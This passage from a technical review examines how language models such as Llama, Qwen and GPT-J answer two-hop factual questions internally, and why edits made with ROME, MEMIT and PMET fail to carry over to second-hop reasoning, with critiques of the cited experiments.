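- *Inconsistent*: the model fails the two-hop question but can use the same second fact after a different first hop. For example, it cannot name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship, but it answers "Moscow" when another person or thing leads to Russia.
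- *Incorrect*: the model fails with that second fact after every first hop in the data.

The Llama groups contained 1,005, 1,032 and 1,240 questions, and the Qwen groups 241, 252 and 275. Which of the two kinds of failure a question counts as depends partly on the data set. If only one other first hop leads to Russia, there is only one other test of whether the model can use the fact about Moscow, so the question is more likely to be classed as "incorrect".

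The table gives the percentage of questions in which Patchscopes detected each item.

| Item and position | Llama: correct | Llama: inconsistent | Llama: incorrect | Qwen: correct | Qwen: inconsistent | Qwen: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, end of first-hop phrase | 63.1 | 75.2 | 48.7 | 71.2 | 74.1 | 46.7 |
| Bridge entity, last position | 67.8 | 59.8 | 17.7 | 52.9 | 63.7 | 18.9 |
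| Second relation, last position | 66.9 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 44.8 |
| Final answer, last position | 56.5 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 25.2 |

In the inconsistent group, the bridge entity usually reaches the last position, but the answer rarely follows. Yao and colleagues infer that the signal is too weak to trigger the second hop. Late arrival is a poor explanation for this group in Llama, because the bridge entity first appeared at the last position at layer 9.8 on average, earlier than in the correct group (13.2).

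Patchscopes shows whether an entity is detectable but doesn't measure how strong its signal is, so a weak signal remains a hypothesis. In Llama, the second relation is also missing more often in the inconsistent group than in the correct group, and a model that has Russia but not "capital" at the last position would also fail. The Qwen results are better evidence for a weak signal, because the second relation appears as often in the inconsistent group as in the correct one.

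In the incorrect group, the bridge entity rarely appears at the last position. When it does, it tends to appear late, at layer 21.1 on average in Llama and 13.5 in Qwen. Yao and colleagues infer a *propagation failure*, in which the bridge entity forms but does not reach the last position.

The first row of the table complicates this diagnosis. In the incorrect group, the bridge entity is also detected less often at the end of the first-hop phrase, where it should form, so in some of these questions the model may have had no bridge entity to move to the last position. Still, poor formation cannot account for most of the loss. In Llama, detection is about a quarter lower in the incorrect group than in the correct group at the first-hop phrase, and about three quarters lower at the last position. In Qwen, it is about a third lower at the first-hop phrase and nearly two thirds lower at the last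 position.

Yao and colleagues tested both diagnoses. If the signal is weak, back-patching should help by strengthening it. If the bridge entity has not reached the last position, copying the hidden state there from the end of the first-hop phrase should help more. As they had predicted, back-patching worked better on the inconsistent group, and copying usually worked better on the incorrect group.

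But both repairs had high success rates in both groups, so the case for two separate causes rests on a difference in degree. The copied state may also contain more than the bridge entity. In "the capital of the country of citizenship of Dostoyevsky", the model reads "capital" before it reaches the end of the first-hop phrase, so the state there could already hold the second relation, or even "Moscow". Copying it would then give the model the answer without a second hop. A fairer test would copy the state from a prompt that contains only "the country of citizenship of Dostoyevsky".

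The exact layer numbers are also somewhat uncertain. Biran et al. and Yao et al. applied the same probe to the same queries in two versions of Llama 3 8B. Biran et al. found the bridge entity at the last position in 37% of correctly answered questions, on average at a slightly later layer than the final answer. Yao et al. found it there in 67.8%, more than five layers before the answer. Instruction tuning and different rules for selecting questions could explain the discrepancy, but it is large for a result meant to show the order of the two steps.

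Some failures fit neither diagnosis, because the wrong entity has too much influence. When asked for the country of the creator of *Hamlet*, one of Yao and colleagues' models had "England" as its leading answer around layer 27, then wrote "Denmark". It had completed the reasoning, but an association with the play displaced the result. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a related finding by Yu and colleagues that errors often occur when high-layer features at the first relation's position favour the bridge entity so strongly that it outranks the final answer. That would explain why small models answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, and strengthening the bridge entity would presumably make such errors worse.

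### Why the later layers might lack the fact

The proposed path does not explain why a model that can recall that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono when asked directly should be unable to do so in its later layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in an eight-layer transformer small enough to train from scratch. Its facts linked arbitrary symbols, so it could not draw on associations from ordinary text.

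One experiment divided the facts into two groups, A and B. The model was trained on every fact individually, but on two-hop examples made only from group A. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact came from group A, even if the first came from group B. When the second fact came from group B, its accuracy stayed near chance, although it had learned both facts.

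The failure did not come from the first hop, since the logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5. As training went on, the researchers could more often replace that representation with one from a different fact about the same entity, including facts from group B, and still get the right answer. The model had thus learned a common representation of each entity that a second hop could use.

The problem lay in the upper layers. When the model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output token. Training on single facts therefore never requires the upper layers to find an object from an entity and a relation. The researchers checked this by fitting a linear function from the hidden state at layer 5 to the one at the last layer. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only turn the answer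 into a token. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, because those layers had to do more than that.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained only layer 5 and above on the individual facts from group B, presenting each as a pair of hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing two-hop questions rose substantially, even though the training included no two-hop examples. This is more direct evidence than back-patching provides, because giving the upper layers the missing ability largely removed the failure.

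An eight-layer model trained on random symbols is very different from Llama, which was trained on many facts in many contexts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend is one of 100,000 individuals. In most settings, the model rarely answered these questions correctly for a held-out group of individuals, even when it had correctly identified the friend and recalled the birthday in separate questions.

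An edited fact resembles a group B fact in that an ordinary edit trains the model to answer a direct question but not to use the fact as a second step. However, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and found that the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. A two-hop question with one edited fact has the same mix, so newness alone does not explain why an edited fact goes unused.

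### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models resolve hops in order through their layers. Most of the evidence for that order comes from two-hop questions, so they used MQuAKE, which has longer chains. They applied Patchscopes as Biran and colleagues did, to questions where GPT-J and Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the full question and each fact in the chain. If the hops run strictly in sequence, the first bridge entity should appear at an earlier layer than the final answer, and the gap should grow with the number of hops.

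The table shows the average layer at which the first bridge entity and the final answer each became decodable. The bridge entity was read at the last token of the subject's name, and the final answer at the last position. The last column covers only the Llama 3 questions in which both were decodable.

| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: final answer | Llama 3: first bridge entity | Llama 3: final answer | Llama 3: questions in which the answer came first |
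|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

In Llama 3, the final answer appears earlier as the chain gets longer, and in four-hop questions it comes before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. On these averages, it occurs only in this case, although in three-hop questions GPT-J's answer slightly precedes the second bridge entity (5.05 against 5.24).

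In the 258 two-hop cases that Liu and colleagues could compare, the bridge entity came strictly before the answer in 57.4%, the answer came first in 37.2%, and the two appeared together in the rest. The sequential order is therefore the more common one, but Liu and colleagues' statement that they observed no inversion in two-hop questions is true only of the averages.

Some of the exceptions may be noise. Patchscopes can produce near-random text from the lowest layers, and such text often mentions well-known countries and cities that happen to match an answer. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they filtered the whole data set at once, and to 0.8 when they filtered each question separately. They do not estimate how often noise alone would reverse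 the order in a single question.

A model may also reach the answer through a shortcut, an association it learned from seeing the question's first entity and the answer together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions where the two might have occurred together. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which a model might answer just from having seen her name near "United States". Liu and colleagues required correct answers to every single-hop question, but this does not rule out shortcuts, and an answer that becomes decodable at layer 4 could well come from one.

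Liu and colleagues treat such associations as part of how a model reasons. Their *recall-and-extract* account extends an earlier description of how models answer single-hop questions. In this account, MLPs in the lower layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and attention in the higher layers then extracts those needed for the answer. Recall happens "vertically", as successive layers add facts at one token position, and "horizontally", as later positions recall whatever the preceding words make likely. At the final "is" in the *Imagine* question, the preceding words may already suggest "Yoko Ono", whether or not "John Lennon" has become decodable.

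They express this as a sum over routes,

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $e_n$ the final answer and $\pi$ a route to it. One route goes hop by hop, and another recalls the answer directly. The equation itself is just the rule for adding up probabilities and would hold for any model. What matters is how much the direct route contributes.

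Liu and colleagues reversed the causal tracing used to design ROME. They ran the model normally, replaced one internal activation with the corresponding one from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing lower-layer activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing activations at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last few tokens mattered much less than the subject.

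This suggests that the direct route matters in GPT-J but much less in Llama 3. That is hard to reconcile with the layer averages, because Llama 3 is the model in which the answer appears before the first bridge entity. Evidently the answer can be decodable early without having much effect on the output, so the order alone is weak evidence of which route Llama 3 relies on.

The two accounts also explain failures differently. When a model knows every fact in a chain but answers the full question incorrectly, Liu and colleagues find that facts from later hops are harder to decode in the lower layers, especially at the last position. They call this insufficient recall. They also find questions where the final answer is present in the higher layers but no more prominent than the bridge entities, which they attribute to attention failing to extract it. Yao and colleagues infer a similarly weak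 signal, but for the bridge entity rather than the final answer.

Back-patching is consistent with both accounts. According to Biran and colleagues, it lets a bridge entity that was resolved late pass through the layers that hold the second fact. According to Liu and colleagues, it compensates for poor recall by putting richer information into the lower layers. Back-patching a state that represents only John Lennon, taken from a prompt that never mentions a spouse, could distinguish the two accounts. If Biran and colleagues are right, that state should be enough for the model to produce "Yoko Ono".

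The sequential account still describes the most common way a model answers a two-hop question. The bridge entity usually appears before the answer, and replacing it at the last position usually changes the answer to match. However, the evidence does not support a fixed division of the layers into a first-hop block and a second-hop block, and in chains of three or four hops even the order of the hops is in doubt. Editing a model to change Spain's capital to Hartford can affect an answer that the model reaches through Spain, but it may not affect a direct association between Barcelona and Madrid. If the edited model still answers "Madrid", the bridge entity, Spain, may have appeared too late to activate the edit, or the model may have answered without using it.

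## Edits written in layers the second step does not read

An edit to Spain's capital changes the weights of a few layers in the lower part of the network. If the Barcelona question brings up Spain only in the upper part, the edited layers have already run by then. Zhang and colleagues use this timing to explain why edited models still answer "Madrid". Their depth argument has four steps:

1. When a question names Spain, the model looks up the capital in shallow MLP layers, at the last token of "Spain".
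2. When the model has to infer Spain, it looks up the capital in deeper MLP layers, at the last position of the prompt.
3. Locate-then-edit methods change only the shallow layers.
4. The deeper layers therefore still hold "Madrid", and the Barcelona question still returns it.

The claim about editing methods is the easiest to confirm. In GPT-J, ROME usually edits layer 5 or 6, while MEMIT and PMET edit layers 3 to 8. WISE edits near the top, but models edited with it directly recall too few of the edited facts to test the argument well.

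The argument also assumes that a model stores the same fact in both its lower and its upper layers. This is plausible for a fact that often appears in training text as the second step of an inference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch, and its upper layers could supply only facts that had served as a second step during training.

### Where GPT-J uses the bridge entity

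To find the layers involved, Zhang and colleagues studied GPT-J before any edit. They took single-hop and two-hop facts from MQuAKE-CF, wrote them as sentences to complete, and kept those that GPT-J completed correctly without examples in the prompt, so their results describe successful reasoning.

They first applied the logit lens at the last position. In two-hop prompts, the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. In single-hop prompts, the subject had no clear peak before the answer began to build up. So by the time Spain is prominent at the last position of the Barcelona question, layers 3 to 8 have already run there.

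The model might not use the bridge entity even if the lens finds it, so the researchers removed it and checked whether the answer suffered. Take the hidden state $h$ at the last position in some layer, with vocabulary scores $s = W_U h$. The target scores $s^*$ are the same, except that every token of the bridge entity gets the lowest score in the vocabulary:

$$s^*_j = \begin{cases} \min_k s_k & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to "Spain"} \\ s_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

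The intervention then changes $h$ so that its scores come as close as possible to the target,

$$h^* = h + \arg\min_{\Delta h} \lVert W_U (h + \Delta h) - s^* \rVert^2,$$

and the model runs on from $h^*$. The effect is the drop in the probability of "Madrid" after the last layer.

The match can only be approximate. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the token scores cannot all change independently. Lowering the score for "Spain" may also lower the score for a related word such as "Madrid". In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe correcting for this by adding back some of the answer's own vocabulary vector until the probability of "Madrid", as read at that layer, returns to its earlier value. Any drop in that probability at the end of the network must then come from how later layers process a state that lacks "Spain".

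Removing the bridge entity in layers 17 to 19 clearly lowered the probability of the answer. In single-hop questions, the same kind of intervention had no significant effect except at the input layer.

As a control, the researchers removed a random token unrelated to the bridge entity or the answer, which had no significant effect in any layer. This control is fairly weak because a random token usually has a low score already, so pushing it down to the minimum barely changes the hidden state, whereas removing a prominent word changes it a lot. Removing an equally prominent word that is irrelevant to the answer would be a fairer test. The plots also show negative effects as zero, which hides any layers where removing the bridge entity made the answer more likely.

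Even with a better control, this experiment would not show which part of a layer uses the bridge entity, because attention in the later layers also receives the altered state. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the MLPs alone, removing the bridge entity from one MLP's output at the last position. The answer's probability fell when they did this in layers 17 to 21, while the control had negligible effects. They conclude that the model uses the bridge entity to retrieve the answer from deeper MLP layers, and they report a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B.

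This second experiment, as the paper describes it, has a problem. The researchers measured the answer's probability from the output of the same MLP they had altered, instead of at the end of the network, but changing an MLP's output cannot change what that MLP has already looked up. Both probabilities come from the same vector, before and after an adjustment, and with the correction from the appendix they should be nearly equal.

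The caption of the corresponding single-hop plot mentions the MLP's *input*. If the researchers removed "Spain" from the input, a drop in the output's probability for "Madrid" would be good evidence that the MLP uses Spain to find its capital. If they altered the MLP's output instead, we can learn little about retrieval from the result.

The first experiment doesn't have this problem, and its result agrees with what Yao and colleagues found when they swapped the bridge entity at the last position. We can therefore be fairly confident that successful two-hop answers often depend on the bridge entity being at the last position in layers somewhat above the middle of the network. It is less certain that MLPs in those layers hold the second fact.

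### Other evidence on depth

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, estimated which parts of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters, 36 layers) matter for two-hop questions. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) and whose edges are the signals between nodes.

For each question they ran two prompts. A clean prompt might ask for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and a corrupted one would ask the same about Lionel Messi. The score of an edge $e$ estimates how much the output would change if the signal on that edge alone switched from its corrupted value to its clean one:

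$$\phi(e) \approx (x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_e}\Big|_{k/m},$$

where $x_e$ is the signal and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the output. The method takes the gradient at $m = 5$ points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, because a gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component. This approximates activation patching without a separate run for every edge.

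Across 100 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, the scores formed three groups. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10, where standard methods make their edits. A second cluster of MLPs stood out around layers 17 to 22, and both attention heads and MLPs were strongly active in layers 29 to 35. Zhao and colleagues say only that the middle cluster may reflect the model combining facts.

That caution seems right, since these scores come only from two-hop questions, and direct questions might produce the same middle cluster. The researchers compare the two kinds of question for one chain, from the game *Crysis 2* to its developer Crytek to the English language. For the two-hop question, the model used components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that it did not use for the direct question about Crytek, but one chain is weak evidence for a general difference.

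They also patched each of the 720 heads individually, restoring its clean output in an otherwise corrupted run and measuring how much of the preference for the right answer came back. They did this once with the first-hop question, whose answer is the bridge entity, and once with the full two-hop question. Only 54 heads recovered at least 1% of the preference for either answer. Of these, 14 mainly restored the bridge entity, 9 mainly restored the final answer and 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the final-answer heads, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016).

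The bridge heads are in later layers than one might expect if they only prepare the second hop. One reason could be that the first-hop test has the model output the bridge entity. The test therefore finds heads that help the model answer "Portugal", which may not be the heads that represent Portugal when the model works out Portugal's head of state. Zhao and colleagues argue against a rigid division by layer because most of the heads contributed to both answers.

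In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two roles of single neurons in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. An MLP neuron consists of one row of the first matrix, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input, and one column of the output matrix, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response.

A *value neuron* directly raises the probability of the answer. If $v$ is what the neuron adds, $h$ the state before the addition and $w$ the answer, its importance is

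$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h).$$

A *query neuron* makes a value neuron respond more strongly, though it may have no visible connection to the answer itself. The researchers measure this effect by the inner product of the query neuron's column with the value neuron's row. In the Barcelona question, query neurons would add information about Spain that activates value neurons for Madrid.

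In GPT-J, query activity in two-hop questions came one or two layers before value activity. The researchers switched off the 100 most important query neurons in layers 16 and 18, the two layers with the strongest query activity. They report that the model's capability fell by 46.2% for layer 16 and 61.9% for layer 18. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while all other layers together lost only 12. This is better evidence for a chain of retrieval in the MLPs than the output experiment on GPT-J, because switching off neurons in one layer changed activity in the next.

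Yang and colleagues give inconsistent locations for the query and value neurons in GPT-J. Their main analysis places query neurons in layers 16 to 18 and value neurons in layers 28 to 30, although GPT-J has only 28 layers. Their experimental settings list layers 3 to 8 for queries and 26 to 28 for values. PMET already edits exactly layers 3 to 8, which would contradict their explanation that existing methods fail partly because they don't edit the query layers. The reported ranges are closer for Qwen3-8B, with queries in layers 27 to 29 or 25 to 27 and values in layers 30 to 32 or 28 to 32.

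The table shows the main results side by side. The GPT-J layers come from Yang and colleagues' ablation, and the Qwen3-8B layers come from their main analysis.

| Model | Finding | Layers | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Removing the bridge entity lowers the answer's probability (Zhang and colleagues) | 17–19 | 61–68% |
| GPT-J | Switching off query neurons reduces value neurons above them (Yang and colleagues) | 16–19 | 57–68% |
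| GPT-2 Large | Middle cluster of important MLPs (Zhao and colleagues) | 17–22 | 47–61% |
| GPT-2 Large | Late cluster of heads and MLPs (Zhao and colleagues) | 29–35 | 81–97% |
| Qwen3-8B | Query and value neurons (Yang and colleagues) | 27–32 | 75–89% |

All three papers find important activity well above the layers that ROME, MEMIT and PMET edit. The two results for GPT-J agree closely, but there is no common range of layers across models. Someone editing Qwen3-8B to reach the second hop could not reuse GPT-J's layer numbers, even after adjusting for the number of layers.

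The agreement also holds mainly for the last position. At the end of the subject's name, Liu and colleagues could read the bridge entity in GPT-J much earlier, between layers 4 and 5 on average. Their figure is for the layer where the entity first appears, and some of these appearances may be noise, whereas the logit lens results are for the layer where the signal peaks. But if Spain is already present at "Barcelona" by layer 5, an edit in layers 5 to 8 could in principle act there and would not be too early.

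### Direct questions also involve deep layers

The depth argument depends on direct questions using shallow layers and second hops using deep ones, but this difference is less clear than it sounds.

The evidence that models look up facts in shallow layers when answering direct questions comes largely from causal tracing by Meng and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues add that removing the subject's name at the last position barely affects a direct answer. This fits the idea that the model has already looked up the answer at the subject's position, but it doesn't show in which layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced facts one at a time and found some of them in layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J.

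Yang and colleagues ranked GPT-J's MLP layers by their importance for direct questions. The top five were layers 20, 24, 16, 18 and 15 for nationality, and layers 22, 24, 16, 21 and 15 for continents. According to the depth argument, these same layers should matter for second hops.

The ranking favors deep layers over shallow ones because it measures direct contributions to the answer at the last position. A shallow MLP that recalls Madrid at the word "Spain" gets little or no credit if attention carries the result to deeper layers. Parts of the ranking also look unreliable. For languages and for sports teams, the MLP layers listed are the same as the attention layers and in the same order, which would be very unlikely by chance.

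Still, if deep MLPs add to the old answer even when the question names Spain, they presumably keep doing so after a shallow edit. The edited model nevertheless answers "Hartford" to the direct question, so the new fact must outweigh their contribution there. The untouched copy of the old fact in the deep layers can therefore explain why the Barcelona question returns "Madrid" only if the shallow edit also contributes too little to that question to outweigh it.

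### First-hop and second-hop edits compared

According to the depth argument, a shallow edit should work in the first hop, where the question names the edited subject, and fail in the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET edits in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, using about 300 two-hop cases of each kind from MQuAKE. They presented each case both as a question and as a sentence to complete. The results are in per cent.

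| Model and answer counted as correct | First-hop, question | Second-hop, question | First-hop, sentence | Second-hop, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, old answer | 50.62 | 41.72 | 20.31 | 18.63 |
| PMET-edited model, new answer | 64.29 | 2.93 | 43.37 | 4.60 |

Zhang and colleagues explain in their appendix that they scored the unedited model on the old answers and the edited model on the new ones. The unedited row, labeled "Base", therefore shows how well GPT-J handles the original chains. The difference in first-hop accuracy between 50.62% for the unedited model and 64.29% for the edited one doesn't show that editing improved accuracy, because the new answers may be easier or harder to reach. They involve different facts, as with the mayor of Hartford and the mayor of Madrid.

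Before the edit, GPT-J chained the original facts about as often in second-hop questions as in first-hop questions, so the second-hop questions were not much harder in themselves. After the edit, the model gave the new answer in 64.29% of first-hop questions and 2.93% of second-hop questions.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the sample. In He and colleagues' tests with ROME in layer 5, first-hop accuracy was less than half as high. Zhang and colleagues also sorted all 3,000 MQuAKE instances by where the edits fall in the chain, including three- and four-hop questions and instances with several edits. This breakdown is more informative in one respect, because it gives the percentages of both old and new answers before and after the PMET edit.

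| Position of the edits | Instances | New answer before | New answer after | Old answer before | Old answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | 1,824 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 38.4 | 23.6 |
| Middle | 390 | 16.9 | 16.1 | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| End | 786 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 44.3 | 41.9 |

After an edit in the middle or at the end of the chain, the model gives the new answer no more often than it did before the edit, and it gives the old answer nearly as often. This fits the last step of the depth argument well, because a model whose reasoning had merely broken down would give the old answer much less often.

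In the same breakdown, the unedited GPT-J already gave the new answer to 7.0% of the end-of-chain questions, perhaps because many replacements are common answers such as large countries. A score of 2.93% or 6.5% after editing may therefore include no cases where the model used the edit.

When the edit was at the start of the chain, the model gave the new answer in only 12.1% of instances and still gave the old one in 23.6%. Longer chains and multiple edits probably explain much of the difference from the 64.29% in the two-hop sample. Depth alone would not explain so many old answers when the edited subject appears in the question, unless the model often reaches the final answer without using the edited fact.

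A more basic limitation of the comparison is that first-hop and second-hop edits differ in more than the depth of the lookup. Only the first-hop question contains the word "Spain", at which PMET computed the edit. An edit that responds only to that word would produce the same gap in any layer. Testing the effect of depth alone requires moving the same edit between layers.

### Moving the edit to a deeper layer

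He and colleagues repeated their layer-5 test with ROME edits in layer 10, 15 or 20 of GPT-J, using the same 240 first-hop and 359 second-hop questions. The model always output the most probable next token. They tested the edited fact on its own with a rewording of the prompt used to make the edit.

They expected first-hop edits to work best in low layers, so that the result is ready in time for the second hop, and second-hop edits to work best in high layers, so that the first hop has already finished. The table gives the accuracies they measured, in per cent. The "ratio" columns give two-hop accuracy divided by accuracy on the direct question.

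| Edited layer | First-hop edit: direct | First-hop edit: two-hop | Ratio | Second-hop edit: direct | Second-hop edit: two-hop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 0.31 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 0.25 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 0.20 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 0.10 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 0.36 |

As predicted, when the edited layer changes from 5 to 20, two-hop accuracy falls from 28.3% to 3.3% for first-hop edits and rises from 3.9% to 10.0% for second-hop edits.

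The fall for first-hop edits is partly due to weaker edits, since accuracy on the direct question also falls, from 92.5% to 31.7%. Going by the ratio, the model's use of the edited fact drops by about two thirds, which is a large effect but smaller than the drop in the raw figures.

For second-hop edits, the correction has the opposite effect. Two-hop accuracy rises even though the model answers far fewer direct questions correctly, so accuracy relative to direct recall increases about sevenfold. He and colleagues make a similar correction, dividing by accuracy on reworded prompts, and find the same two opposing trends.

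A deeper edit could help because the matrix ROME alters processes every position, although ROME computes the edit at the last token of "Spain". In layer 5, no representation of Spain has reached the last position of the Barcelona question. By layer 20 one has, and if it resembles the edit's key, the altered matrix will return something close to the new value at that position.

Accuracies of 3.9% and 10.0% are only 14 and 36 of the 359 questions. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but some of these answers may not involve the edited fact. He and colleagues don't report how often the unedited GPT-J gives the new answers. In Zhang and colleagues' end-of-chain group, it did so 7.0% of the time. A constant rate of lucky answers could explain much of the score at layer 5, but not the rise by itself, because the questions stay the same.

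Leakage might explain some of the rise. On 100 facts from CounterFact, He and colleagues checked whether the model still preferred the original answer for related subjects, which the edit should leave alone. It did so 76.3% of the time after edits in layer 5 and 65.6% after edits in layer 20. A late edit that makes "Hartford" more likely in many questions about capitals would sometimes lead the model to give that answer to the Barcelona question without using Spain as an intermediate step. One check is to ask the same edited model for the capital of the country where Lyon is. If it answers "Hartford" there too, its answer about Barcelona doesn't show that it used Spain.

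The rise is also too gradual for a strict version of the depth argument. If the second lookup happened only in layers 17 to 21, edits in layers 5, 10 and 15 should be equally useless, and edits in layer 20 should work much better. Instead, accuracy improves between layers 5 and 10, before the bridge entity peaks at the last position. Perhaps the second lookup begins at different depths in different questions, or happens partly at other positions. Either possibility is more consistent with the overlap that Zhao and colleagues found among attention heads than with two separate blocks of layers.

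The most serious difficulty is that editing even the best single layer still fails on 90% of second-hop questions. Part of this is loss of recall, because after an edit in layer 20 the model correctly answers only 28.1% of the reworded direct questions. On the CounterFact sample, a layer-20 edit made the new answer more probable than the old one for 94% of the original prompts but only 73% of their paraphrases, compared with 100% and 99.5% for layer 5. A deep edit therefore usually works on the original prompt but depends much more on the exact wording, which He and colleagues link to keys that vary more between phrasings in higher layers.

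The ratio of 0.36 is close to the 41.72% of Zhang and colleagues' second-hop questions that the unedited GPT-J answered, which suggests that an edit in layer 20 that survives rewording may be almost as usable in a second hop as an original fact. But the samples and prompts differ, and the ratio is not the accuracy on facts that passed the direct test, because some of the 36 correct answers may belong to facts that failed it. The facts that passed may also be a favourable selection, since an edit that responds to a reworded mention of Spain is probably more likely to respond to an inferred Spain. If so, the high ratio would reflect how broadly the edit responds as much as which layer it is in.

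### Depth in edited models

The lens results and the removal of the bridge entity come from an unedited GPT-J, so they cannot show that the same layers cause the failure after an edit. Showing this would require finding that the edited model retrieves the old fact in those layers, and then changing the answer by intervening on them.

Yang and colleagues come closest, in a single example on Qwen3-8B. Their editing method, ACE, changes both query and value layers. They undid only the deep value edits, which left the query layers edited, and asked where the sport that Tim Duncan plays originated. At the final word, "from", the MLP importance score fell from 0.95 to 0.56, and the words most associated with that position changed from "USA" and "America" to "country" and "many". Almost nothing changed at "plays", where the leading word was "basketball".

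This result is consistent with the deep layers supplying the second fact. But basketball did originate in the United States, so the example cannot show whether the model used a new fact or one it already had. Also, without the deep edit, the model loses the specific answer, whereas the depth argument predicts that it would return to the old answer.

A test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that editing the deep MLPs is not enough for multi-hop questions. They trained all the MLPs in GPT-2 Large on the edits from 1,000 MQuAKE cases and kept everything else fixed. The model correctly answered 58.85% of single-hop questions but only 26.00% of multi-hop questions. When they also trained the attention parts, single-hop accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.40%, but multi-hop accuracy rose to 39.30%.

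If unedited deep MLPs were the whole problem, making every MLP trainable should have removed most of it. Depth could still explain the failure, because training on direct statements does not require the deep layers to store the fact in a form that a second hop can use. The lower layers can satisfy the training objective on their own. But this explanation implies that an edit must both be in the right layer and respond to the state that the model produces when it infers the subject.

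Back-patching in a PMET-edited model could separate these two requirements. In the Barcelona question, copying the last position's hidden state from layer 17, where Spain is prominent, into layer 2 would send the inferred representation of Spain through the edited layers. If the answer becomes "Hartford", and the same patch in the unedited model still gives "Madrid", the edit was usable but the second hop took place after the edited layers. If the answer remains "Madrid" even though the patched state still carries Spain through layers 3 to 8, the edited weights do not respond strongly enough to Spain in that form.

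## Edits whose trigger the later step does not reproduce

An edit can fail to change the model's answer even when it is in a layer that runs after the model has inferred Spain. ROME alters one MLP's output matrix so that the key the model produces at the word "Spain" returns a new value. The altered matrix adds the new content only to the extent that the incoming key resembles the original. If the model infers Spain instead of reading the word and produces a different key, the matrix returns nearly the old value and the model answers "Madrid".

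### How much of the edit a key receives

ROME's formula makes the condition exact. Multiplying the edited matrix $\hat W$ by any key $k$ gives

$$\hat W k = Wk + g(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

The new content is the vector $v^* - Wk^*$, which is the same for every input. Only the number $g(k)$ varies, and it equals 1 when $k = k^*$.

In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have the same length. Then

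$$g(k) = \frac{k^{*\top} k}{\lVert k^* \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two keys. A key with a cosine of 0.8 receives 80% of the write, one with a cosine of 0.5 receives half, and an orthogonal key receives nothing.

The share of the write needed to change the answer depends on how strongly the model favours the old one. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Hartford" by 6 points in the model's scores before the softmax, and the full write shifts the difference by 10 points in Hartford's favour. If the effect is proportional to the share written, the outcomes are as follows.

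| Cosine with $k^*$ | Share of the write | Score of "Hartford" minus "Madrid" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | +4 | Hartford |
| 0.8 | 80% | +2 | Hartford |
| 0.5 | 50% | −1 | Madrid |
| 0 | 0% | −6 | Madrid |

The write shrinks gradually, but the answer flips abruptly at a share of 60%. The answers alone don't distinguish a half-strength write from no write.

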